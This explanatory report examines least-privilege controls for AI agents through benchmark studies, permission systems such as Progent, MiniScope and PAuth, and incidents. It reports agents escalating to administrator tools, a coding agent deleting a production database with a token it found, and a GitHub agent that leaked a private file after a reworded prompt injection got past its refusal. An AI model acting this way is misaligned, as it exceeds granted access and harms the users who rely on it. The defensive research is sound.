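*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (June 2026), which found that many agents used more powerful tools than they needed, also tested whether prompts and training reduce this. Each of its 544 simulated scenarios offered three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that any of the six could do the job. The first call to each lower-privilege tool failed with a temporary error unrelated to permissions, but a second call would have worked. The higher-privilege tools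 worked immediately. The agent had five turns, and using a higher-privilege tool before trying all three lower-privilege ones counted as a violation.

In one scenario, a user asked an agent running on a small model, Qwen3-4B, to enrol a student in a biology course. The agent tried an ordinary enrolment tool, which returned a message to retry because the service was briefly unreachable. The agent then enrolled the student with an administrator's tool that bypassed the usual checks, although it hadn't tried two other ordinary tools.

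Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 64.9% of scenarios, whereas Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 each broke it in under 10%. Even the better models broke it more often after failures. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool straight away in 5 scenarios, after trying one lower-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

The standard prompt allowed agents to try other tools after a failure, so an agent that switched to a more powerful one wasn't breaking any instruction. The researchers then added an instruction to follow least privilege and to retry at the same level first. This reduced violations in the three small Qwen3 models they tested, but the effect weakened once tools began to fail.

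General safety training did not reliably reduce the use of over-privileged tools. After Qwen2.5-7B was trained against harmful requests, its score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its use of over-privileged tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Ministral-8B's use of such tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. Training specifically on tool choice worked better. The researchers showed models examples of restraint, then rewarded them for finishing with lower-privilege tools and penalised them for escalating early. The rate of over-privileged tool use fell to 27.02% for Qwen3-8B, 39.71% for Qwen3-4B, and 18.93% for a version of Qwen3-4B trained to reason at length.

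The researchers made the ordinary tools fail on purpose, but temporary errors are common in real software too.

### Prompts that ask for restraint

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *OVERACT*, tested whether agents look up more private data than a user asked for. They wrote 720 requests in eight areas such as banking and healthcare, each with six tools, and identified the smallest set of tools that would satisfy each request's literal wording. Seven models handled the requests three times under each prompt. Without added instructions, every model called more tools than necessary on average, and overall they called 1.72 tools for each one needed.

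The table shows what happened when the researchers added each of five instructions to the prompt. The ratio can fall below 1 because agents sometimes missed a tool they needed.

| Instruction | Tools called per tool needed | Share of needed tools called |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.72 | 93% |
| Use only the tools on this exact list | 0.96 | 95% |
| Do only what the user explicitly asked | 1.42 | 89% |
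| Access the minimum data and follow least privilege | 1.18 | 86% |
| Restate the request before acting | 1.74 | 96% |
| Ask a question if the request is ambiguous | 1.09 | 74% |

Instructing agents to ask a question might work better in practice than it did in the test, which supplied no answer when an agent asked one. Instructing them to follow least privilege reduced unnecessary calls, but they also missed more of the tools they needed.

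The exact list worked very well, even though it was only an instruction in the prompt. However, the researchers already knew which tools each request needed, and a company with that knowledge could withhold the others. When the researchers added extra tools to the list, the agents' unnecessary calls increased roughly in proportion, so a permissive list offered little protection.

Some of these calls may have been helpful. When someone asks for "an update on my finances", a strict reading allows only the current account balance, but many people would also want to see their savings. People who judged 340 extra calls considered 71.2% unwanted, 17.0% neutral and 11.8% welcome. When the request was precisely worded, they considered 93.3% of the extra calls unwanted.

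Zhang and colleagues also told agents to justify each planned call from the user's words and remove any they couldn't justify. For four of the models, this reduced the ratio on the less precise requests from 2.28 to 1.68. Asking only for justifications raised it to 2.42, perhaps because finding a reason for a call made the agent more willing to make it.

### Whether better models could replace enforcement

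These experiments give some support to the view that enforcement may be only a temporary measure if training keeps improving. The best models in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* escalated far less than the worst, targeted training more than halved one model's escalation rate, and a clear list of permitted tools made agents much more restrained. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that Claude Code took no unauthorised actions when the prompt spelled out what the user had authorised, but took them in 17.1% of the same scenarios when the prompt did not.

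A more capable model isn't always more restrained. In *OVERACT*, DeepSeek-v4-Pro had a ratio of 2.39, compared with 1.18 for the older DeepSeek-v3, partly because the older model also missed many of the tools it needed. A model's restraint can also depend on the software around it. Qu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the most restrained models in the tool-choice study, overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on which coding product it ran in. The lowest rates came from a product that asks before continuing, but the products differ in other ways too, so its permission policy may not explain the whole gap.

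Neither *When Lower Privileges Suffice* nor *OVERACT* involved an attacker. An attacker can keep trying, so even a low failure rate adds up. If an attack works 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. But if the agent has no permission to release payments and no way around that limit, repeating the attack does not make it more likely that a payment is released.

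The experiments show that training and prompts have so far made overreach less common but haven't set a limit on it. A future model might be reliable enough to trust with more access, but the company would have to judge that from tests, which may not include the trick that an attacker eventually finds. The company can, however, check directly whether the finance system refuses a release request from the agent's account.

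Better behaviour by the model is still valuable within the permissions it has been granted, because no policy check can determine which of two permitted payments the clerk wanted. It matters more when those permissions are too broad, as they often are when a company doesn't know in advance which ones the task will need.

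## Working out which permissions a task needs

The company could write the invoice agent's four permissions by hand because the agent does the same job every morning. Most agents get more varied work. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The list turns out to include posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, and one of those emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger.

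A person can write the list of permissions for a task, a program can calculate it from what each tool requires, or a language model can propose it from the user's request. Most systems combine these approaches.

### Grants written by people

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tests the simplest arrangement. Researchers listed each task's permitted actions and resources beforehand, and the model couldn't add to the list. When the agent asked for anything else, the service refused and the agent got a separate step to recover. An attacker can't change such a list by sending an email, but somebody has to study every task before the agent starts.

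Writing the list also takes skill. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) argue in *MiniScope* that correct policies require security expertise and that rules fixed in advance often don't fit what an agent ends up doing. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) calls hand-written policies error-prone even with software to check them for mistakes.

A company can reduce the work by writing only the outer limits on permissions. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan proposes a ceiling on each role's permissions, a classifier that picks permissions for the current task, and a list of combinations that no task may have. For example, the invoice agent's ceiling might include reading outside mail and sending mail, while the list stops any single task from getting both.

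### MiniScope: calculating permissions from published scopes

MiniScope, the system built by Zhu and colleagues, uses information that services already publish, such as Gmail's list of which OAuth scopes authorise each operation. It places scope A below scope B in a hierarchy if B permits everything that A permits. It ignores the scopes' names, which can be misleading. Outlook's Mail.Read, for example, isn't below Mail.ReadWrite in the hierarchy, although its name suggests that it would be.

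Before acting, the agent submits a plan of the calls it intends to make. MiniScope then looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan, where the cost of a scope is the number of operations it permits. Let x(v) be 1 if MiniScope selects scope v and 0 if it doesn't. The problem is then:

minimise the sum of cost(v) × x(v) over all scopes v, such that at least one selected scope permits each call in the plan

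This is an integer linear program, a standard type of problem that existing software can solve exactly. Taking the narrowest scope for each call would be easier, but it can grant too much. Suppose the invoice agent plans to read a purchase order and a supplier record. The orders.basic scope permits three operations (reading, listing and commenting on orders). The finance.read scope permits five, including reading and listing orders and reading supplier records, but not commenting. Taking the narrowest scope for each call selects both scopes, whose operation counts add up to 8, and lets the agent comment on orders unnecessarily. The solver selects only finance.read, with a count of 5. Choices like this are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations can be authorised in more than one way.

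An agent starts with no permissions. When its plan needs some, MiniScope prompts the user, who can allow them once, for the session or permanently, or can refuse. The agent receives a session token, while MiniScope keeps the user's real credentials. A checker compares each call with the permissions attached to the token. It blocks any call outside them, returns an "insufficient permission" error and hands the task back to the user. If a later plan needs more, the solver keeps the scopes already granted and finds the additions that grant the least extra privilege, which the user must also approve.

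Zhu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to reply to an email about a film night. The email contains an instruction to delete the message after replying, and the agent adds the deletion to its plan. MiniScope then prompts the user for permission to delete mail, which a reply doesn't require, and the user can refuse.

MiniScope's calculation takes the agent's plan as given. It finds the fewest permissions needed for what the agent plans to do, which may differ from what the user asked for, and only the user can catch the difference. Like the OAuth scopes it relies on, MiniScope doesn't restrict the details of a call. It also merges scopes that permit the same operations on different objects, such as reading public calendar events and reading the user's own.

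Counting operations is also a crude measure of risk. A scope that permits only deletion scores lower than one that permits five kinds of reading. Zhu and colleagues let developers use a different measure, but *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that they don't discuss whether more than one set of permissions can have the lowest score. If two sets tie, the software has to pick one, and they may not be equally dangerous.

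Zhu and colleagues tested whether language models could do this calculation instead, giving five models the same plans and lists of scopes. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the solver 70–83% of the time, and two open models, Qwen3-30B and Llama-3.1-70B, matched it 20–34% of the time. For requests that involved several applications, GPT-5's choices permitted 12% more operations than the solver's on average, and Qwen3-30B's permitted 119% more, even though nobody was attacking the models.

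People who configure commercial products also request more permissions than the products need. Zhu and colleagues list results for nine ChatGPT and Claude connectors, six of which requested more than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector offered only functions that read mail. Those functions required scopes covering 32 operations, but the connector requested scopes covering 50, including operations that delete mail.

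### Progent: a policy written by a model and checked by a solver

In Progent, a language model writes the policy and ordinary software enforces it. The model receives the user's request and a list of tools, and it outputs rules that allow or forbid a tool under certain conditions. Progent stores these in JSON Schema, a common format for describing data, but a simplified form is easier to read. Suppose the clerk asks the agent to draft payments for this morning's invoices from suppliers S-104, S-118 and S-131. The policy might be:

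```
Written by the company, for every task:
  forbid release_payment      when { true },
         fallback return "Only the clerk can release payments."
  forbid draft_payment        when { 5000 <= amount }

Written by the model, for this task:
  allow  read_mail            when { folder == "supplier invoices" }
  allow  read_purchase_order  when { true }
  allow  read_supplier        when { true }
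  allow  draft_payment        when { supplier in ["S-104", "S-118", "S-131"] }
```

The company has to set the $5,000 limit because the clerk didn't mention it and the model couldn't have inferred it from her request. Progent applies the company's rules first, and the model's rules can't override them. Within each set, it checks the forbidding rules before the allowing ones. Like the default-deny monitor described earlier, it refuses any call that matches no rule.

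By default, Progent returns a message that explains the refusal, repeats the user's original request and suggests trying other tools or inputs. A developer can make it stop the agent or ask the user instead. This policy's conditions cover only the inputs of the call itself, so the finance system would have to check whether a supplier's bank account is on file.

The policy can change as the agent learns more. After each call, the model first decides whether the policy might need updating, without being shown the result of the call. If it decides that an update might be needed, it then reads the result and proposes a new policy. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, compares the two. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that policy P allows. Progent adopts the new policy P′ automatically only if

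A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that P′ allows nothing that P didn't. If it turns out that S-118 sent no invoice, the model might drop S-118 from the list. The solver finds no newly permitted call, so the change takes effect. If a fake invoice persuades the model to add S-140, the solver finds one, a draft payment to S-140, and the change needs approval. The same would happen if the model tried to add a tool for sending mail.

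Progent's operator decides who gives that approval, and can refuse or accept every expansion, set a rule for each tool, or ask a person. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can only shrink, a property that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

### PAuth: checking the exact details of a request

A limit of $5,000 still lets the invoice agent draft a payment of $4,999 for a $4,800 invoice. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond OAuth* that a user who tells an agent to pay $100 hasn't agreed to $499 just because the company's cap is $500. Their system, PAuth, treats the request itself as the authorisation and lets each service work out which calls the request implies.

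In their main example, a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. The user signs the text so that the agent can't alter it, and both banks receive a copy. On each bank's server, a language model translates the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The bank never runs this program. Ordinary software extracts the parts that determine each call the bank should expect, which Sharma and colleagues call a slice. Chase's slice amounts to this:

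```
let balance = Citi.getBalance(my Citi account)
assert balance > 1000
Chase.transfer(from my Chase account, to Citi, balance / 4)
```

When the agent asks Citi for the balance, Citi returns the figure, say $1,200, in a signed record that also states how it was obtained. The agent attaches the record to its transfer request. Chase verifies Citi's signature, checks that $1,200 is more than $1,000, calculates that a quarter of it is $300, and accepts a transfer of that amount to Citi. If a planted instruction leads the agent to ask for $301, or to name a different recipient, Chase asks the user whether to allow that specific transfer. The grant never widens automatically, and it ends when the task is done. If the model can't produce a valid program after two more tries, the server authorises no calls.

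PAuth has trouble with values that come from free text. If the user asks the agent to email the balance to the third address in a contacts file, no service can calculate the address in advance, so the mail service asks the user. The agent can avoid this by looking up the address first and having the user sign a rewritten request that includes it. The invoice agent would constantly run into this problem, because the amounts arrive as text in suppliers' emails. The clerk could ask for drafts at the prices in the purchase orders, which the finance system can sign for, but she would have to confirm any charge that appears only on an invoice.

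PAuth also requires each service to run a language model on the request and read its full text, so a bank would learn about parts of the task that don't concern it. Sharma and colleagues consider this unavoidable, since a service can't check an agent against a task it hasn't read.

### Choosing tools step by step

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the agent's list of tools at every step. Before deployment, it finds the agent's tools in the code and runs the agent to confirm what each one does. It then labels the tools by risk. By default, tools that only read are low-risk and tools that change something are high-risk.

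During the task, the agent proposes its next calls. If they are all low-risk, it gets every low-risk tool. If they are all high-risk, it gets only the tools it proposed, and a second language model must approve each call. If the agent proposes a mixture, the high-risk calls have to wait for a later step. The second model reads a short summary of progress, not the agent's reasoning. If it rejects a call, the rejection goes into the agent's context so that the agent doesn't keep trying it.

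A misled agent can still get a high-risk tool by proposing it, so protection against a harmful call depends largely on the second model's judgement. This part of AgenTRIM is therefore closer to a behavioural control than Progent's fixed rules are. The summary also draws on the results of earlier calls, which an attacker may have written.

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (June 2026) describes a method called risk-aware causal gating, in which each tool has a contract listing what must be true before the tool runs, what it changes, how risky it is and what authorisation it needs. Software then shows the agent a tool only if the task depends on it and, for risky tools, only if there is trusted evidence of authorisation. In the paper's own benchmark, RiskGate, the method exposed no high-risk tool without authorisation and stopped the targeted high-risk calls that attackers injected.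 This works only if the evidence comes from a source the attacker can't write to. If an email claiming that a clerk had approved a payment counted as evidence, an attacker could fake the authorisation by sending one.

Agents can also gain permissions through add-on skills. *SkillScope*, published in May 2026, combines a skill's written instructions and code into one graph of possible steps, looks for steps that go beyond the user's task and constrains the paths that lead to them. It identified 6,590 of 68,312 real skills, or nearly 10%, as over-privileged. With its constraints in place, skills triggered 88.56% fewer over-privileged actions. The estimate of nearly 10% depends on the accuracy of the detector, which scored 94.53% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. It also counts a skill with one over-privileged action the same as a skill with many.

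### What the tests found

Researchers often test these systems on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that simulates an agent handling banking, Slack messages, travel bookings or office work such as email and calendars. Betser and colleagues used a version with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 variants in which an attacker has planted instructions in material the agent reads. In one case, the user asks the agent to deal with a file that contains an instruction to send money to the attacker. The benchmark records how often the attacker succeeds and how often the agent completes the user's task with and without an attack.

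The table gives the main results. The rows come from different tests, so they can't show which system is best.

| System and source | Test | Attack success | Task completion | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, Shi and colleagues | AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as agent and policy writer | 39.9% without, 1.0% with | About the same | 6% of policy updates were expansions |
| Progent, Shi and colleagues | ASB, another injection benchmark, with GPT-4o | 70.3% without, 3.9% with | About the same | No time or cost figure |
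| MiniScope, Zhu and colleagues | Synthetic requests for ten real applications, 2025 | Outside the evaluation | Outside the evaluation | 1–6% more time; simulated users had to confirm 18–60% of requests |
| AgenTRIM, Betser and colleagues | AgentDojo, early 2026 | Substantially lower with the control | Higher than without the control | About 1.85 times the time and twice the cost |
| PAuth, Sharma and colleagues | 100 tasks and 634 hostile calls, with GPT-4.1, 2026 | Calls with altered details all pass under OAuth scopes; no hostile call passed under PAuth without asking the user | 71 of 100 original tasks and all 100 rewritten ones ran without asking the user | $0.002–0.038 per task for translation, paid by each server |

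Even the two AgentDojo rows aren't directly comparable. Betser and colleagues plot AgenTRIM against Progent and other defences, but they took the other systems' results from those systems' own papers. Shi and colleagues removed two of AgentDojo's injection tasks, in which the attacker only tries to make the agent prefer one legitimate hotel over another.

Shi and colleagues measured Progent's 1.0% attack success rate with every expansion approved automatically, to simulate a careless user, so the solver never blocked anything. It's encouraging that GPT-4o wrote good policies and was rarely tricked into loosening them, but the test didn't measure how much protection comes from requiring approval for expansions. Attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time when the first policy stayed unchanged throughout the task, and never when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion.

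The version of GPT-4o in these tests dates from August 2024, and newer models may gain less from Progent. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the agent, attacks succeeded only 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it.

Progent and AgenTRIM both left reading largely unrestricted in these tests. For Progent, Shi and colleagues allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools in every AgentDojo task, and AgenTRIM makes all its low-risk tools available whenever the agent proposes a low-risk call. Low attack rates on AgentDojo are therefore much stronger evidence about limiting what an agent can change or send than about limiting what it can see.

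To test PAuth, Sharma and colleagues replayed a correct run of each task and then submitted calls with a changed amount, the wrong recipient, an unrelated tool or a skipped condition. This is a good test of the checking software, but they didn't try to mislead an agent. The 100% figure for task completion also comes from requests that the researchers had rewritten to be complete and unambiguous, and 29 of the originals were incomplete or ambiguous. For instance, "Update my rent payment" became a request that stated the new rent.

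### A model that can be misled is writing the policy

Least privilege is supposed to protect the user when a model goes wrong, yet Progent and PAuth both use a model to set the limits. In Progent's main test, the same model was both the agent and the policy writer. Zhu and colleagues object that a developer can tell the policy-writing model to follow least privilege but can't guarantee that it will, and that an attacker may be able to mislead it too.

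One defense is to write the policy before the model reads anything an attacker could have written. Progent's first policy depends only on the user's request and the list of tools. PAuth's translator reads the task and the tool descriptions but has no access to the web or other outside data. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies this idea to coding agents. A model predicts what the task will need, and software turns the prediction into a limit on the agent's permissions before the agent opens any project file. Sub-agents can receive only permissions within that limit.

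This removes the easiest route for an attacker, and Progent's 2.5% with a fixed policy suggests it works fairly well. It doesn't stop ordinary mistakes like those the models made when choosing scopes for Zhu and colleagues. Users may also paste a stranger's text into the request. Shi and colleagues assume the request is harmless, whereas Zhu and colleagues explicitly don't trust everything in it. Surapani and colleagues raise a similar worry about PAuth, that a manipulated prompt could lead to a broader slice than the user intended. A policy fixed at the start also can't handle Alice's to-do list, because the agent has to read the email to learn what the task is.

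The second reply is that software checks whatever the model writes. Progent's solver can't be manipulated into classifying an expansion as a narrowing. But it only compares the new policy with the old one, and doesn't check either against what the user wanted. If the first policy allows sending mail to anyone, the solver will never flag that permission. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* warns that hostile tool results may loosen Progent's policy through its updates, which remains possible with automatic approval. Under that setting, Shi and colleagues tried three attacks on the update step, including one that told the model to permit all tools, and found only a marginal increase in successful attacks.

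Narrowing permissions can do harm too. A planted instruction might cause the model to remove S-104 from the list of suppliers, and Progent would apply the change without human approval. The agent then couldn't pay a real invoice from S-104 until someone approved restoring the supplier. This is a much smaller harm than paying a thief, but it might be enough for an attacker who only wants to disrupt the company's work.

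PAuth's exact matching gives a stronger defence against bad translations. Most errors would produce a rule that doesn't match the correct call, so the user gets an unnecessary question. Sharma and colleagues argue that an error would very rarely let an attacker's payment through, because the mistaken rule would have to contain the attacker's account number and amount by chance. This argument is convincing for wrong values but less so for missing conditions. If the translator left out the condition that a purchase must cost under $80, an agent could buy something for $120 and the bank would find that the payment matched the cart total.

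The last option is to ask the user. Having a person review Progent's policies reduced successful attacks to zero, but Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never allow unrestricted payments and would reject any attempt to add a malicious address. Many users would be less careful. PAuth also assumes that users carefully review each task before signing it.

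None of these replies removes the circularity, but a fixed outer limit makes it much less serious. If the company's rules forbid the agent to release payments, a misled policy writer can't permit it. At worst, a bad policy gives the agent everything the company's rules allow, which is what the agent would have had with no task policy. Letting a model choose permissions within that limit can therefore reduce the agent's access without adding to it. The danger is that a company trusts the model's policies so much that it stops maintaining the limit.

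### Costs that researchers rarely measure

Surapani and colleagues note that the field has no agreed way to evaluate these systems. They would measure how many attacks a system prevents, along with false denials, the burden on users, delays, compatibility with a company's existing login and permission software, and whether the system preserves records for audits. Most of the tests above cover only some of these.

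A task completion rate can miss false refusals. If Progent wrongly refuses a call and the agent finds another way to finish, the task counts as a success, although the user waited longer and paid for more model calls. When an agent fails a task, the completion rate also doesn't show whether a refusal caused the failure or the model would have failed anyway. Researchers could tell these cases apart by having people label which refused calls the task needed.

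PAuth's results depend on what counts as a false refusal. In 29 of the original 100 tasks, the user got at least one question. Sharma and colleagues consider these questions correct because the requests were incomplete. A user who thought "book a table" was clear enough might disagree, and someone has to spend time rewriting requests to avoid the questions.

The best estimate of the burden on users comes from a simulation by Zhu and colleagues. They had a language model generate three months of Gmail requests, then simulated users with different attitudes to risk. Users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, which at 20 requests a day would be roughly 4 to 12 interruptions. Approving each operation separately took more confirmations, four times as many for one simulated user. But simulated users don't get tired or irritated, and they don't start clicking "always allow" because they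 are in a hurry.

Somebody also has to keep these systems up to date. MiniScope depends on current documentation of each service's scopes, AgenTRIM on sensible risk labels, and causal gating on a contract for every tool. When a service adds a tool or changes what an existing one does, a person may have to revise all of these. The overhead figures cover computing time and model fees but not the staff hours this work takes.

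## How narrower permissions reduce the damage from a compromise

An agent's permissions limit the harm that a compromise can do. The worst harm a compromised agent could do with its permissions is called its blast radius. This takes into account all the access the agent has, including any it could gain by using a password it finds in a file.

Removing permissions can shrink the blast radius or leave it unchanged, but can't enlarge it. Suppose a larger grant H contains every permission in grant G. Anything an agent could do with G it could also do with H, so

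B(G) ≤ B(H)

where B stands for the worst harm an agent could do with a grant. The two sides can be equal. A company could strip nine of the fourteen operations from the clerk's login, but if drafting and releasing payments were among the five left, an attacker could steal just as much money as before. The number of permissions removed is therefore a poor measure of how much safer an agent has become.

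### Fewer compromises or smaller ones

A company's expected loss depends on how often something compromises the agent and on how much each compromise costs:

expected loss per year = compromises per year × average loss per compromise

Better training, warnings in the prompt and filters on incoming text mostly reduce the first number. Narrower permissions mostly reduce the second.

Suppose that planted instructions and the agent's own mistakes compromise the invoice agent ten times a year. With the clerk's full login, each compromise could cost the company up to $2 million. With the narrow grant, which only allows drafts under $5,000 to accounts already on file, each could cost up to $5,000. These figures are invented. If every compromise does as much damage as it can, the yearly losses are:

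| | 10 compromises a year | 5 compromises a year |
|---|---|---|
| Broad grant, $2 million each | $20 million | $10 million |
| Narrow grant, $5,000 each | $50,000 | $25,000 |

Narrowing the grant saves $19.95 million a year, compared with $10 million from halving the number of compromises. To save as much with the broad grant, the company would have to cut compromises from ten a year to one every 40 years. Narrowing the grant saves more than halving the number of compromises whenever it cuts the average loss per compromise by more than half.

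The company can do both, but once the grant is narrow, halving the number of compromises saves only $25,000 a year. The company then has less reason to pay for a slightly more resistant model.

### What the numbers assume

Most compromises would do less than the maximum damage used in the table. An agent that misreads an invoice, for example, might waste ten minutes of the clerk's time. Suppose that only one compromise in 100 does the maximum damage and the rest do none. The yearly loss then falls to $200,000 under the broad grant and $500 under the narrow one, but the loss under the broad grant is still 400 times as large. That ratio would change if attackers did the maximum damage more often under one grant than under the other, which is quite possible, since stealing $5,000 is easier than stealing $2 million.

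The narrow grant's ceiling holds only if the number of drafts is also capped. Without that cap, the forty drafts of $4,900 mentioned earlier would cost the company $196,000 if the clerk released them all, and ten such compromises a year would cost $1.96 million. That is about a tenth of the loss under the broad grant, but 39 times the figure in the table.

Multiplying by ten assumes that the losses are independent and add up. But a company with only $2 million in the bank can lose that amount only once, and a sensible company would switch the agent off after the first theft. The realistic comparison might then be between one loss of $2 million and one of $5,000.

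Several agents can also be compromised at once. Suppose the company runs ten invoice agents on the same model, and one fake invoice fools them all on the same morning. The average yearly loss needn't change, but the company now takes the whole loss at once, and it might survive a $2 million loss but not a $20 million one. Narrow permissions are therefore more valuable than their effect on the average loss, because they also limit how much the company can lose in a single day.

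Finally, the table holds the number of compromises fixed when the grant changes. That number could fall if attackers lose interest in an agent that can't pay them much, or rise if the clerk checks its drafts less carefully because she thinks it is harmless. The table also omits the cost of the work that the narrow grant leaves to the clerk.

### Testing the claim on real incidents

Narrow permissions would help greatly if the real numbers were close to those in this calculation. We can learn from real incidents whether the access that led to harm exceeded what the task needed, and whether narrower access would have prevented the harm.

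The four incidents below are selected cases, so they can't show how often broad access leads to harm. Three became public because something went wrong, and in the fourth, researchers set out to cause a failure. Nobody publishes a list of agents with broad permissions that never caused trouble. Any claim about what narrower permissions would have changed is also a judgement about events that didn't happen. The controlled evidence is more limited and comes from simulations, such as the test by Aljumaily and colleagues described earlier.

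### PocketOS and the token for changing domains

PocketOS is a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. According to the AI Incident Database, its production database, the one its customers were using, was deleted on 24 April 2026. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, describes a coding agent working on a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing changes. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

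The agent found that a credential didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It searched for a token that would allow this and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it worked for every operation in the account. One request deleted the production database and the backups stored in the same volume, which Crane said took nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived at rental businesses to collect cars, and the businesses had no record of who they were.

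The agent's task required access to staging but not to production. Nobody had knowingly given it the power to delete the database, but it had that power because it could read the file that held the token. A review of the agent's listed tools could easily have missed this.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be restricted by operation, environment or resource, and that every token is "effectively root" (all-powerful). Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He says Railway offers tokens for a whole account, a workspace, or a single project and environment, and that PocketOS's token had the broadest scope. He concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required.

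Even if Abdelwahab is right, the narrower token might not have prevented the deletion. The scopes he lists restrict where a token works, and he doesn't mention one that allows domain changes but not storage deletion. If the domains belonged to the production service, a token for that environment might still have allowed the deletion. A token limited to domain changes would have prevented it, and so would a sandbox that kept the agent away from the file. Since such a token might not have been available, PocketOS might have needed the sandbox to limit the agent to its task.

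The agent also had written instructions against destructive actions. Crane quotes the agent's later statement that it had guessed and broken its rules. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it, but both companies quote the same deletion command, so there is little doubt about what the agent did.

PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup. Railway later recovered the data, as Abdelwahab reports and Tom's Hardware confirms. At the time of the incident, someone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion by direct request took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. The delay reduces the loss from a bad deletion without removing anyone's permission to delete, so it would also help when deletion is part of the task.

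### GitHub's agents and the private repository

GitHub Agentic Workflows let a team describe a task in ordinary language and have an agent carry it out in response to events in a code repository. In July 2026, Sasi Levi's *GitLost* showed how such an agent could leak private files. Levi works for Noma Security, which sells access controls for agents and so benefits from attention to such attacks.

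Levi's workflow started when an issue (a request or bug report) was assigned to someone. The agent read the issue and replied in a public comment. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. The researchers opened an issue that looked like a routine request from a sales executive but contained instructions for the agent. The agent then copied a file from a private repository into its public comment. An attacker would have needed only the ability to open an issue.

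GitHub had a behavioural defence against this. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that the model refused the planted instruction at first but complied after a small change in wording.

The agent's access to private repositories went beyond GitHub's default. According to GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations*, an agent's reading tools normally cover the current repository and public ones, and a developer has to authorise access to other private repositories separately. GitHub also offers a setting that restricts reading to the current repository. Expert Insights attributes the leak to a workflow with too many permissions and a guardrail that attackers could bypass with the right wording.

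To answer a public issue, the agent needed only to read that issue, and perhaps the code in the same repository, and to post a comment. With only those permissions, the planted text could still have misled the model, and an attacker might have made the agent post something silly or offensive, but the agent would have had no private file to leak.

Limiting the agent's permissions would be harder if its job were to answer public questions using private code. The agent would need to read the private repository, so the company could instead remove its permission to post publicly. For example, the agent could write its answer in a private place for an employee to check and publish. GitHub's existing limit on writing is not enough here. GitHub makes its agents read-only by default and sends their changes through pre-approved operations, but these include commenting on an issue, and approving that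 kind of operation doesn't ensure that the text is safe to publish.

The leak described in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) required an agent that could read strangers' text, open private files and publish its answer. Removing any one of those permissions would have blocked it. The article quotes Vijendra Malhotra, a part-time chief technology officer, as calling anything in a private repository that an agent can access "one well-crafted issue away from public". That is too broad, because an agent can have access to private files without having the other two permissions.

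GitHub has since made narrow access more convenient. Every workflow can use a built-in token, which, according to GitHub's documentation from February 2026, can't access other repositories. At that time, the token also couldn't authenticate with Copilot, GitHub's AI system. In June, GitHub announced in *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026) that teams could run agentic workflows on the built-in token instead of storing a long-lived personal one. Developers can still add a broader token when they want an agent to read several private repositories.

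Noma ran the demonstration on its own repositories, so no customer lost any data. The demonstration shows that the leak is possible, but not how many organisations have given an agent this combination of permissions.

### The stolen Salesloft Drift tokens

Salesloft's Drift powers an AI chatbot on many corporate websites (Krebs on Security, 2025). Customers connected it to other services, including Salesforce, where companies keep their customer and sales records. Drift held an OAuth token for each connection.

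The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte's client alert, *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, reports that intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole OAuth tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from the Google threat intelligence group that tracked the theft, reports that the thieves used the tokens from 8 to 18 August to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations* reports that up to 700 customers were affected.

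The thieves used the chatbot's credentials directly and didn't have to mislead the chatbot, so no improvement in the model's behaviour would have helped. The incident is still relevant to agents because a credential's permissions place the same limits on anyone who uses it.

The thieves queried records of support cases, customer accounts, users and sales opportunities. They then searched the stolen data for passwords and keys to other services, including Amazon's cloud. The breach therefore also exposed any system outside Salesforce whose password someone had typed into a support case.

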